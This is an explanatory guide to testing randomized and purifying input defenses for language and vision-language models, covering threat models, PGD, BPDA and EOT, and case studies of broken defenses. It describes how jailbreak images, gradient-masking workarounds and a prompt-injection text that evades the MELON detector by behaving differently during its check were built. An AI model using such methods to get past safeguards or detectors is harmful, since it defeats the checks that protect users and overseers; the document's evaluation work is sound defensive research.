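# How to test randomized and purifying input defenses for language and vision-language models

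## What the defenses do and what an adaptive attack is

A preprocessing defense alters an input before it reaches an AI model and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers first built these defenses to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model err. They now propose similar defenses for language models and for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. For these models, the usual threat is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained or instructed to refuse.

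Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran a small test of one such defense in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They adjusted the pixels of an image until MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, became likely to produce a set of 66 hateful sentences. The image weakened the model's safety training well beyond those sentences. When they paired it with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, 66.0% of the outputs were toxic, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary image. They then passed the optimized image through DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and has an image-generating model clean it up. The toxic share fell to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with no attack.

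This is a good result against that image. But the optimization had run against MiniGPT-4 alone, so it had not searched for a pattern that survives noising and cleaning, and the test doesn't show whether one exists. Qi and colleagues warn that an attack built with the defense in mind might get through. Their other results give some reason for caution. An image whose pixel values had moved by at most 16/255 kept part of its effect after cleaning, with 38% to 50% of outputs still toxic, depending on the amount of noise.

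### Three families of defense

Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the input. A preprocessing defense applies a function $t$ to the input first, so the user gets $f(t(x))$. A stochastic defense draws a new $t$ from a probability distribution $T$ each time it receives an input, so the same $x$ can get different answers. For a fixed step such as JPEG compression, $T$ has only one member. In a vision-language model, $x$ has an image part and a text part, and $t$ may change only one of them. Language models also commonly pick their words at random from a range of likely ones, so the output of $f$ can vary from run to run even when $t$ does not. Qi and colleagues optimized their image against $f(x)$ and tested it against $f(t(x))$.

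Random transformations are the simplest family. Cihang Xie and colleagues, in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), enlarge a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 331 × 331 and place it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The idea is that an attacker's pattern depends on how the pixels line up with the network, so even a small shift spoils it. In the team's own diagnostic test, a one-pixel shift weakened many attack images. The method placed second among the defenses in a 2017 contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), but the team had combined it with a model trained on attack images, so the ranking does not show how much the randomness contributed. Other defenses in this family crop the image, add noise to it, or draw from a larger set of changes. JailGuard,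 a detector for vision-language models that Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, creates several variants of the image by masking, flipping, blurring and resizing it, and treats disagreement among the model's answers as a sign of attack.

Purification goes further and has a generative model, one trained to produce realistic images, rebuild the input. Its premise is that attack images are improbable as pictures, so that a nearby probable picture should lack the attacker's changes. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to an image pixel by pixel, and searches close to the input for the most probable image. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a list of random numbers into an image; the defense looks for the numbers whose image comes nearest to the input and gives that image to the classifier.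 Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure first compute

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ sets the mixture, and then run a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise step by step. More noise drowns more of the attack, along with more of the picture. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, count DiffPure among the stochastic defenses, since it draws new noise for every input. New purifiers for vision-language models keep appearing. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) includes a trial against the attack of Qi and colleagues and leaves broader jailbreak testing to future work.

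The third family works on text prompts. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Other defenses have a second language model paraphrase the prompt, or translate it into another language and back, before the protected model reads it. As with images, the idea is to disrupt a finely tuned input. Automated attacks on language models often end in a string of gibberish tuned one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and changing a few characters can make it ineffective. These defenses probably protect less against jailbreaks that work through their meaning, such as role-play scenarios, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning.

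### How an attacker searches

The standard attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker chooses a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original image, and repeats:

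$$x^{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x^i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^i), y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $B$ is the set of images within the perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules of the test allow. $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ is the pulling back. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. At a step size of 2/255 it can reach the edge of that range in four steps, and the projection then holds it there. (The formula climbs the loss. The word "descent" in the name comes from treating the same procedure as descent on the negative loss.)

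To jailbreak a model, the attacker changes the loss function. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of PGD to raise the probability of their 66 sentences given the image, without using a correct label.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still presents PGD as the standard benchmark attack. PGD has lasted partly because of an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that other methods relying only on gradients would not do much better. They also noted that isolated inputs with much higher loss could still exist. Their evidence concerns plain classifiers, though. Against a preprocessing defense, the attacker needs the gradient of $L(f(t(x)), y)$, but $t$ may have no useful derivative, and the gradient may change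 with each random draw. If PGD stalls for either reason, its low success rate reflects the gradient problem, and harmful inputs may be as common as before.

### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Papers differ on the denominator. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and still labels 400 of those correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 40% over all 1,000 images and 50% over the 800 it labeled correctly without the attack. Gao and colleagues use the second convention.

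Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which the attacker gets the result they want. For a classifier, that result may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack). A targeted attack fails if the model gives a wrong label other than the chosen one, so its success rate and the model's robust accuracy need not add up to 100%.

With language models, it also matters what the success rate counts. In one of their tests, Qi and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 40 harmful instructions and reported the average success rate per attempt. An attacker who needs only one harmful response in ten would succeed more often than that average. Wang and colleagues count a response as a successful attack if any of its toxicity scores exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under that rule, the ordinary image with no attack has an "attack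 success rate" of 34.8%, so a defended model that scores 35% has returned to its normal behavior, and one that scores zero does better than the undefended model does without an attack.

### Adaptive attacks and the asymmetry of evidence

A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs made without regard to the defense under test, like the images in the opening case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. A threat model states what the attacker knows and can query, change and spend. If the defender then alters the defense, the attack has to change too.

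An attack that was adaptive against one defense can therefore be a poor test of the next. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors of almost all of these defenses had done some adaptive testing, but Tramèr and colleagues still cut the accuracy of every one well below the reported figure. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without refitting it to their own.

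The same gap exists for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads for its user). Two of these defenses only rearrange the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from a benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, while an automated search adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

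These reversals happen because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Any particular attack tries only some of the permitted inputs and may miss the worst one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

Running more tests helps little if the tests don't search for failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. They add that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in applying them. A tester who also built the defense is badly placed to notice such a mistake,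 because they were hoping the attack would fail.

A failed attack by competent outsiders is much better evidence for a defense than a static test, though it isn't proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses accepted at a 2018 conference and could not lower the robustness figures claimed for two of them. Both used adversarial training, which means training the model on attack inputs. One of the two, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept about 47% accuracy on a standard set of small images.

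A successful attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the threat model for which the defender made it. Even then, it refutes only the claimed number and doesn't show that the underlying technique is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues write that some versions of the techniques behind the defenses they broke may well help, but that showing this would take a strong adaptive evaluation.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to test

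Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that work on language models lacks most of what made image classifiers testable, and progress was slow even on image classifiers.

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a token in small steps the way PGD changes a pixel, and has to try substitutions instead. GCG, a widely used method of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix. Qi and colleagues compared text and image attacks on MiniGPT-4. Their text attack used about twelve times as much computation as the image attack and raised toxic outputs to 54.8%, compared with 66.0% for the image attack. They caution that better text methods could narrow the difference. For now, people often find jailbreaks that automated search misses, so a failed automated attack on a text defense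 is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run on an image classifier.

There is also no agreed limit on how much the attacker may change. For classifiers, a small limit keeps the original label valid, because a large enough change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. With a language model, a harmful response is unwanted whatever the prompt was, and Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit to use instead. Visual jailbreaks fall between these cases. The image is continuous and PGD works on it, but the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes invisible, and the image that reached 66.0% could take any pixel values.

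Finally, measuring an attack's success requires deciding whether free text is harmful, whereas a label can be checked against a list. Qi and colleagues scored the same outputs with two automated toxicity classifiers and got 66.0% from one and 61.0% from the other. Many researchers now use another language model as the judge. Such judges don't always agree with people, and in many setups they count any response that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. They can also overrate a defense that includes an output filter similar to the judge. The defense can then score nearly perfectly while harmful responses that both the filter and the judge miss still reach the user.

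## Stating the claim: what the attacker knows and may change

Nobody can test the claim that a defense is "robust to adversarial images" unless the defender specifies which changes to an image count. Otherwise, if a tester breaks the defense with a large change, the defender can reply that they meant only small ones. If any change counts, the tester can succeed immediately by substituting a different picture. Carlini and colleagues argue that, for any defense, a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The defender therefore has to write the threat model before the test.

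Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255) and the attacker has full white-box access. An outsider can try to refute this by pushing accuracy below 90% while staying within 0.031. That requires rebuilding the defense, so the defender also has to publish every setting. If a purifier's noise level is unstated, the defender can respond to a successful attack at one level by saying they meant another. Athalye and colleagues recommend releasing the code and the trained model. Only four of the nine defenses they examined came with complete code.

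### What the attacker knows

The table lists what a defender might reveal or hide. It builds on a list by Athalye and colleagues, who think any convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries.

| Item | White-box claim | Narrower claim about a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture and training method | Known | Known |
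| Model weights | Known | Hidden |
| Preprocessor and its settings | Known | Known, unless the claim explicitly depends on hiding them |
| Distribution of the random values | Known | Same as for the preprocessor |
| Random values drawn for a given query | Hidden | Hidden |
| Outputs | Everything, including gradients | Responses, with or without probabilities |

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can see its internal states and can compute any gradient. With black-box access to logits, the attacker can send any input and see the model's score for every possible next token, but nothing inside the model. With generation-only access, the attacker sees only the finished text. An attacker needs white-box access to run PGD through a purifier and a model together. At the other two levels, the attacker has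 to search by trial and error, which is easier with the scores.

These levels of access don't determine what the attacker knows about the defense, so a claim has to state both. Someone with generation-only access to a service may have read the paper that describes its preprocessor, while someone who has downloaded a model's weights may know nothing about the purifier that a company puts in front of it.

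### Which secrets a defender may keep

Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, even when the attacker can't see the model. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is an acceptable secret because its owner can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system.

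Fresh random values meet both conditions. Suppose a service crops each image at a random position. The attacker may know that every position is equally likely and can run the same cropping as often as they like, but they can't know which position the service will draw next. Learning one position doesn't help them predict the next. If the service instead kept one position chosen at installation, each query would give the attacker another chance to work it out. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example, in which the defender adds a fixed random vector to a model's output. The attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

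A secret design meets neither condition. If it leaks, the defender has to invent and test a new defense, and ordinary use of the system can reveal the design. Hiding the random values is legitimate but may add little protection. Chuan Guo and colleagues attributed much of the strength of their random image transformations to the attacker not knowing these values, but Athalye and colleagues later broke the defense without seeing them.

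### What hiding the design was worth to MELON

MELON defends against prompt injection without changing the agent's input, so it isn't a preprocessing defense. But it relies on a secret, and Nasr and colleagues measured how much keeping it secret helps the defense.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs each step of an AI agent, here a language model that can call tools such as email, twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a dummy prompt that asks for a summary. If a tool call from the normal run closely matches one from the dummy run, an instruction planted in the material the agent read probably caused it, rather than the user's request, and MELON stops the agent. Against four fixed attack templates, MELON cut the average attack success rate on the open model Llama-3.3-70B from 28.50% to 1.27%.

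Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on the same model with an automated search, in which another language model keeps rewriting the planted text based on the agent's responses. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense. It succeeded 95% of the time when they simulated an attacker who knew the paper and the implementation, compared with 100% when there was no defense. The informed search soon found an instruction that tells the agent to carry out the harmful task unless it is doing a summarization job, in which case it should only summarize. The dummy run then makes no matching call. One of these planted texts mentions random.txt, a file name from the dummy prompt that Zhu and colleagues print in their appendix.

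A company could easily replace the secret dummy prompt with its own, since Zhu and colleagues found that four other wordings worked about as well against a fixed attack. But this probably wouldn't stop another successful attack text, which exploits the two-run design by giving a harmful instruction for the user's real task and a harmless one for all other tasks.

A fixed template succeeded 23% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' own tests of MELON on this model. Searching raised the success rate by 53 percentage points, and knowing the design raised it by another 19. A tester who can't get the details of a defense should still run a search. Here, though, that tester would have concluded that MELON stopped 24% of attacks when it stopped 5% at most.

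### The case for counting secrecy

Companies that run AI services can object that this attacker is unrealistic, because they don't publish their preprocessors and can limit queries and close accounts. Gao and colleagues criticize random preprocessing but grant that it makes attacks harder for someone who has few queries and knows little about the transformations, because the randomness disturbs the search.

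Experiments support the objection up to a point. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studied attackers who see only the label that an image classifier returns. When the attacker hadn't allowed for a single preprocessor, the attacks needed changes to the image up to seven times as large. One attack needed an average change of 3.6 (the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images) to fool a classifier with no preprocessor. When the system first shrank the image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest, the attack needed 16.5, because much of the change was to pixels that were then discarded. Once the attacker took the shrinking into account, the figure fell to 3.7.

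*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a similar effect for Magika, a model that reads only selected bytes of each file. Attacks prepared on the released model worked much less well against a version that read bytes from different, undisclosed positions, but they succeeded nearly every time when they made larger changes to the file.

Attackers can also find out what the preprocessor is. Sitawarin and colleagues do it by guessing and checking:

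1. The attacker searches for two images that differ by the smallest possible step in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both images sit so close to the classifier's decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to flip one of the labels.
2. They guess a preprocessor, such as a crop to the central 224 pixels, and alter both images in a way that this preprocessor would erase. For a crop, they change only the border.
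3. They send the altered images. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, and the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the change gets through, and a label will probably flip. The attacker repeats the check until chance is an unlikely explanation.

On models hosted on Hugging Face, this took an average of 52 queries for a central crop, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for an arbitrary resizing. The average for resizing dropped to about 49 when the attacker tried only the resizings in common use. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits identified the image-shrinking methods of several commercial AI services from outside, using test patterns that each method distorts differently.

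Sitawarin and colleagues identified only deterministic preprocessors. Fresh randomness on each query would flip labels near the decision boundary even when the attacker had guessed the preprocessor correctly. The attacker would then have to repeat each query and compare label frequencies, and these experiments don't measure how many more queries that would take. Gao and colleagues still think an attacker can infer a random preprocessor and simulate it locally, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations.

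All this supports a claim about what an attacker can achieve with a limited number of queries. For example, an attacker who doesn't initially know the preprocessor, sees only text and sends at most 500 queries gets harmful responses to at most some stated share of requests. The 500 must include the queries used to identify the preprocessor. A limit per image wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who has identified the preprocessor once can use that knowledge in every later attack.

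Such a claim also stops holding once attackers learn the design. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests this is likely, because secrets about a system's setup tend not to last and many components have only a few standard implementations. Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. That seems too strict for a company that wants to know how well its service will resist casual attackers this year. It is the right standard for a published method, or for a model with downloadable weights, which an attacker can run locally without a query limit.

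### What the attacker may change

For image classifiers, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures distance. The two common measures are

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.031 and the ℓ2 norm is about 12.2. If the attacker changes a single value by 0.5, both norms are 0.5. Each attack can be within budget by one norm and far outside it by the other. Carlini and colleagues say that a tester must use the norm in the claim. An attack that is small only by some other measure may be worth publishing, but it doesn't break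 the defense.

With preprocessing, the image the attacker submits and the image the model receives can differ in size. Sitawarin and colleagues measure the attacker's change on the submitted image, which the attacker controls. They also point out that ordinary image files store whole-number pixel values, while many attacks use fractions. A tester should save the attack image as a normal file and reload it before scoring, in case rounding destroys the attack.

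Limits on text attacks usually cap the suffix length, such as GCG's 20 tokens, or the number of edits. An edit limit makes sense when the attacker has to preserve the meaning of an original text, such as a product review that they want a classifier to misread. Someone writing a jailbreak has no such original. For example, Nasr and colleagues broke RPO, a defense that adds an optimized protective text to the prompt, by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts. One of these prompts presents the request as research for a spy thriller. It has no suffix to measure, and counting its edits from a blunt version of the request would be arbitrary. A claim limited to 20-token suffixes can therefore be true without covering such prompts.

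Jailbreak images also don't need a small budget to hide the changes from anyone because, as Nasr and colleagues note, the person attempting a jailbreak is the user. They make the image, upload it and read the answer, so the image can look like colored static. In the prompt injection attack that Trail of Bits built, however, the victim uploads the image, which has to look harmless at full size and reveals its hidden instructions only after the service shrinks it. The right limit for prompt injection is what a person would notice, which a pixel budget roughly approximates.

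For a purifier meant to stop jailbreaks, the natural limit is therefore any valid image up to the maximum file size the service accepts. This is a harder test than a budget of 8/255 or 16/255. A purifier should remove faint noise while keeping what the picture shows, so it will probably also keep an instruction written across the image in large letters.

### A vague claim made testable

Suppose a paper announces that "our diffusion purifier protects vision-language models from jailbreak images". A complete version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

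> We place purifier P, with the released code and settings, in front of model M, with the released weights. We use 200 listed harmful requests, all of which M refuses when they come with an ordinary photograph. An attacker gets a harmful response to at most 5% of them. The attacker knows P and M completely, including the distribution of P's noise, but not the values P draws for a query. They may submit any valid 8-bit image of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The text must be the listed request, word for word. For each request the attacker submits one final image, and M answers it ten times, with fresh noise each time. The attack succeeds if two human raters judge any of the ten answers harmful. We set no limit on the attacker's computation. On a named benchmark of ordinary image questions, M answers 78% correctly with P and 80% without it.

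The text stays fixed because P cleans only images. If the attacker could also rewrite the text, a text jailbreak might succeed no matter what P did to the image.

The benchmark score is needed because a purifier that turned every image into a gray square would stop all image attacks but make the model useless for image tasks. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared MELON with a filter that restricts which tools an agent may use. On Llama-3.3-70B, the filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 4.12% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74.88% without a defense.

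A tester who gets harmful answers to eleven of the 200 requests without rewording them has refuted the claim. If they needed to reword the requests, they have found a weakness in the system but have not refuted the claim.

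## Getting gradients through preprocessing that cannot be differentiated

A tester with white-box access can run a preprocessor as often as they like, but PGD also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image. Let $g$ be the preprocessor, with any random values held fixed. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The first factor, $J_g(x)$, holds the derivatives of the preprocessor's output pixels with respect to its input pixels. The second is the gradient with respect to the image that the model receives, which is easy to compute. If every entry of $J_g(x)$ is zero, the product is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

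*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested a defense that rounds each color value to one of eight levels. A small change usually leaves a value at the same level, so the derivative is zero except where the level jumps, and there it does not exist. JPEG compression smoothly converts blocks of pixels into frequencies, then rounds the frequencies. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches, chosen from a database of a million clean patches for their resemblance to the input. A small change to the input either has no effect on the choice of patch or swaps in a different one.

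Inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker can push a pixel over a rounding threshold or cause a different patch to appear, and some of these changes lead to a wrong label. But the gradient gives PGD no information about how to find them, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues found masking in seven of the nine conference defenses they examined and identified three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of numerical errors or a step like rounding. Stochastic gradients change with every random draw, and the remedy is to average over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long loop, since the chain rule then multiplies one factor per pass. Over two hundred passes, factors of 0.9 shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, while factors of 1.1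 multiply it by almost 200 million. A defense can have several of these problems at once. Quilting, for example, shatters gradients and also picks at random among similar patches.

### Real defense forward, substitute backward

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Its simplest version works like this:

1. The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the current image $x$ and gives the result, $g(x)$, to the model.
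2. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $g(x)$.
3. They use this gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to $x$.
4. They take a PGD step on $x$, pull it back within the perturbation budget, and start again.
5. At the end, they score the final image on the complete, unaltered defense.

Step 3 replaces $g$ with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This is justified because a usable preprocessor returns roughly the picture it received, so $g(x) \approx x$. The actual derivative of $g$ may be far from 1, but across several rounding levels the output rises by as much as the input. The average slope is therefore 1, which is usually enough to choose a direction.

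Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. One pixel is at 0.530, and a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker move it anywhere from 0.499 to 0.561. The classifier gives a wrong label if it receives more than 0.54 for this pixel, and the loss rises by 2 per unit of the received value. The true gradient is 2 × 0 = 0, so PGD leaves the pixel alone. BPDA gives 2 × 1 = 2, which is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel in steps of 0.008:

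| Step | Submitted value | Value after rounding | Label with the defense | Label without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530 | 0.5 | Correct | Correct |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.5 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 0.546 | 0.5 | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.6 | Wrong | Wrong |

The attacker moved the pixel by 0.024, and rounding enlarged the change to 0.1. Rounding does protect some pixels. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can't reach the threshold at 0.55 within the budget. But if pixel values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about 31% of them up a level and another 31% down.

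The last column shows why the attacker uses the substitute only on the backward pass. If they had also skipped rounding on the forward pass, they would have stopped at 0.546, believing the attack had worked. But the real defense rounds 0.546 to 0.5, and the classifier answers correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both directions was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

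The identity function doesn't approximate every preprocessor well. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defenses, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced it on the backward pass with a smooth function in which each digit rises gradually instead of switching from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 was 50% under the inventors' own attack and 0% under BPDA. Any differentiable function that approximates $g$ can serve as the substitute. When there is no formula to smooth, a tester can train a neural network to imitate the preprocessor and use the network's derivatives. Because its gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

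### How three image defenses fell

Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They thought a median filter would probably be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They preferred quilting and total variance minimization. The latter keeps a random selection of pixels and builds the smoothest image that fits them.

Guo and colleagues based their case for randomness on what they called gray-box tests, in which the attacker had the network's weights but didn't know that inputs were being transformed. The random methods did better in these tests than rounding and JPEG, and they called randomness "particularly crucial". But an attacker who doesn't know about a transformation won't try to average over its random values, so the tests couldn't measure how much randomness would hinder an attacker who does try.

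Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the published result, in which the strongest transformations kept over 60% accuracy. They then attacked rounding and JPEG using the identity substitute, and quilting and total variance minimization using BPDA together with EOT. Accuracy for the strongest defense fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack was targeted, and it produced the chosen wrong label every time.

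In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tried to attack their own purifier by writing out its entire pixel-by-pixel process as one very deep network. The gradients vanished, and the attack, which took about ten hours for 100 images, returned the original images unchanged. Song and colleagues counted this as evidence that successful attack images are hard to find, but the attack hadn't tested the defense, because it never changed the images.

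Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through PixelDefend's deep network by treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. This approximation suits PixelDefend particularly well because the purifier could change a pixel value by at most 16/255 in these tests. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

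Defense-GAN was harder to break. It searches for the image closest to the input $x$ among those that a generator $G$ can produce from a list of numbers $z$, by minimizing $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$ over $z$, and replaces the input with the result. The images $G$ can produce make up its manifold, so the defense should remove an attack if attack images lie off the manifold. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) lists the difficulty of computing gradients through this optimization loop as one of the defense's advantages.

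Athalye and colleagues showed that some lie on it. They searched over $z$ instead of over pixels:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is an image that looks like the original, gets a wrong label, and is already on the manifold. Its nearest point on the manifold is itself, so a perfect projector would pass it to the classifier unchanged. The gradient goes through $G$ once and never through the loop, so it doesn't vanish. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this search always succeeded, with changes about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier needs.

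The same images failed against the actual defense because its projector is imperfect. The projector takes a fixed number of descent steps from random starting points and ends up near the best $z$, not exactly on it. This shifts the attack image slightly, enough that the classifier no longer gives the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity on the real projector and succeeded 45% of the time, which left the defense with 55% accuracy.

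In a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) reduced accuracy to 3% at the same budget. They also searched over $z$, but at each step they added different random noise to 100 copies of $G(z)$ and combined their losses. An image that still fools the classifier after many random changes will probably also fool it after an imprecise projection. Most of the 55% accuracy under the earlier attack therefore came from projection error that the attack didn't allow for.

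### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are masked. The percentages in this table are invented and show accuracy after an attack.

| Warning sign | What it looks like in the results | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | One step leaves 45%, and 100 steps of PGD leave 60% | Plot the loss after each step. If it doesn't rise, check the direction and size of the steps, then look for a component that needs a substitute |
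| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Images made for the undefended model leave 50%, and white-box PGD leaves 70% | Remove components one at a time to find the one that spoils the gradient, and apply BPDA to it |
| An attack with no budget fails on some inputs | PGD leaves 20% even when any change is allowed | Repair the attack, perhaps with a different loss, before interpreting results at small budgets |
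| Random sampling succeeds where PGD fails | Trying 100,000 random changes per image turns up errors that PGD missed | Start PGD from the changes that worked, and add a search that doesn't use gradients |
| A larger budget doesn't help | About 70% at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255 | Check that the attack images differ from the originals, and compare PGD with steps in random directions |

A well-run attack shouldn't produce any of these results. For instance, an attacker with white-box access can ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, and one allowed to change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any picture solid gray.

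In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found several signs of uninformative gradients in a defense that puts Hyperprior, a neural image compressor, in front of a classifier. White-box PGD at 4/255 left accuracy at 78.84%, about the same as with no attack, while adversarial images made for the classifier alone lowered it to 48.76%. Even 400 steps at 16/255 left 77.84%. When they replaced the compressor's gradient with a random vector, accuracy was 76.58%, so the real gradient had been no more useful than noise. They then trained a network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients for BPDA, which lowered accuracy to 0.98% at 4/255. Hyperprior is differentiable, so BPDA can be worth trying even when exact gradients exist.

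The third sign appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of classifiers for voting ballots. An iterative attack that could change any pixel to any value still left one small network with 16% accuracy. The researchers concluded that gradients were masked and worked on improving one attack, since more attacks of the same kind would not have helped.

Readers can sometimes spot these signs without running any code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a preprocessing defense accepted at a leading security conference. Sabre's published accuracy on a speech dataset rose from 83.57% with no attack to 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Its published results also include about 93% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image solid gray.

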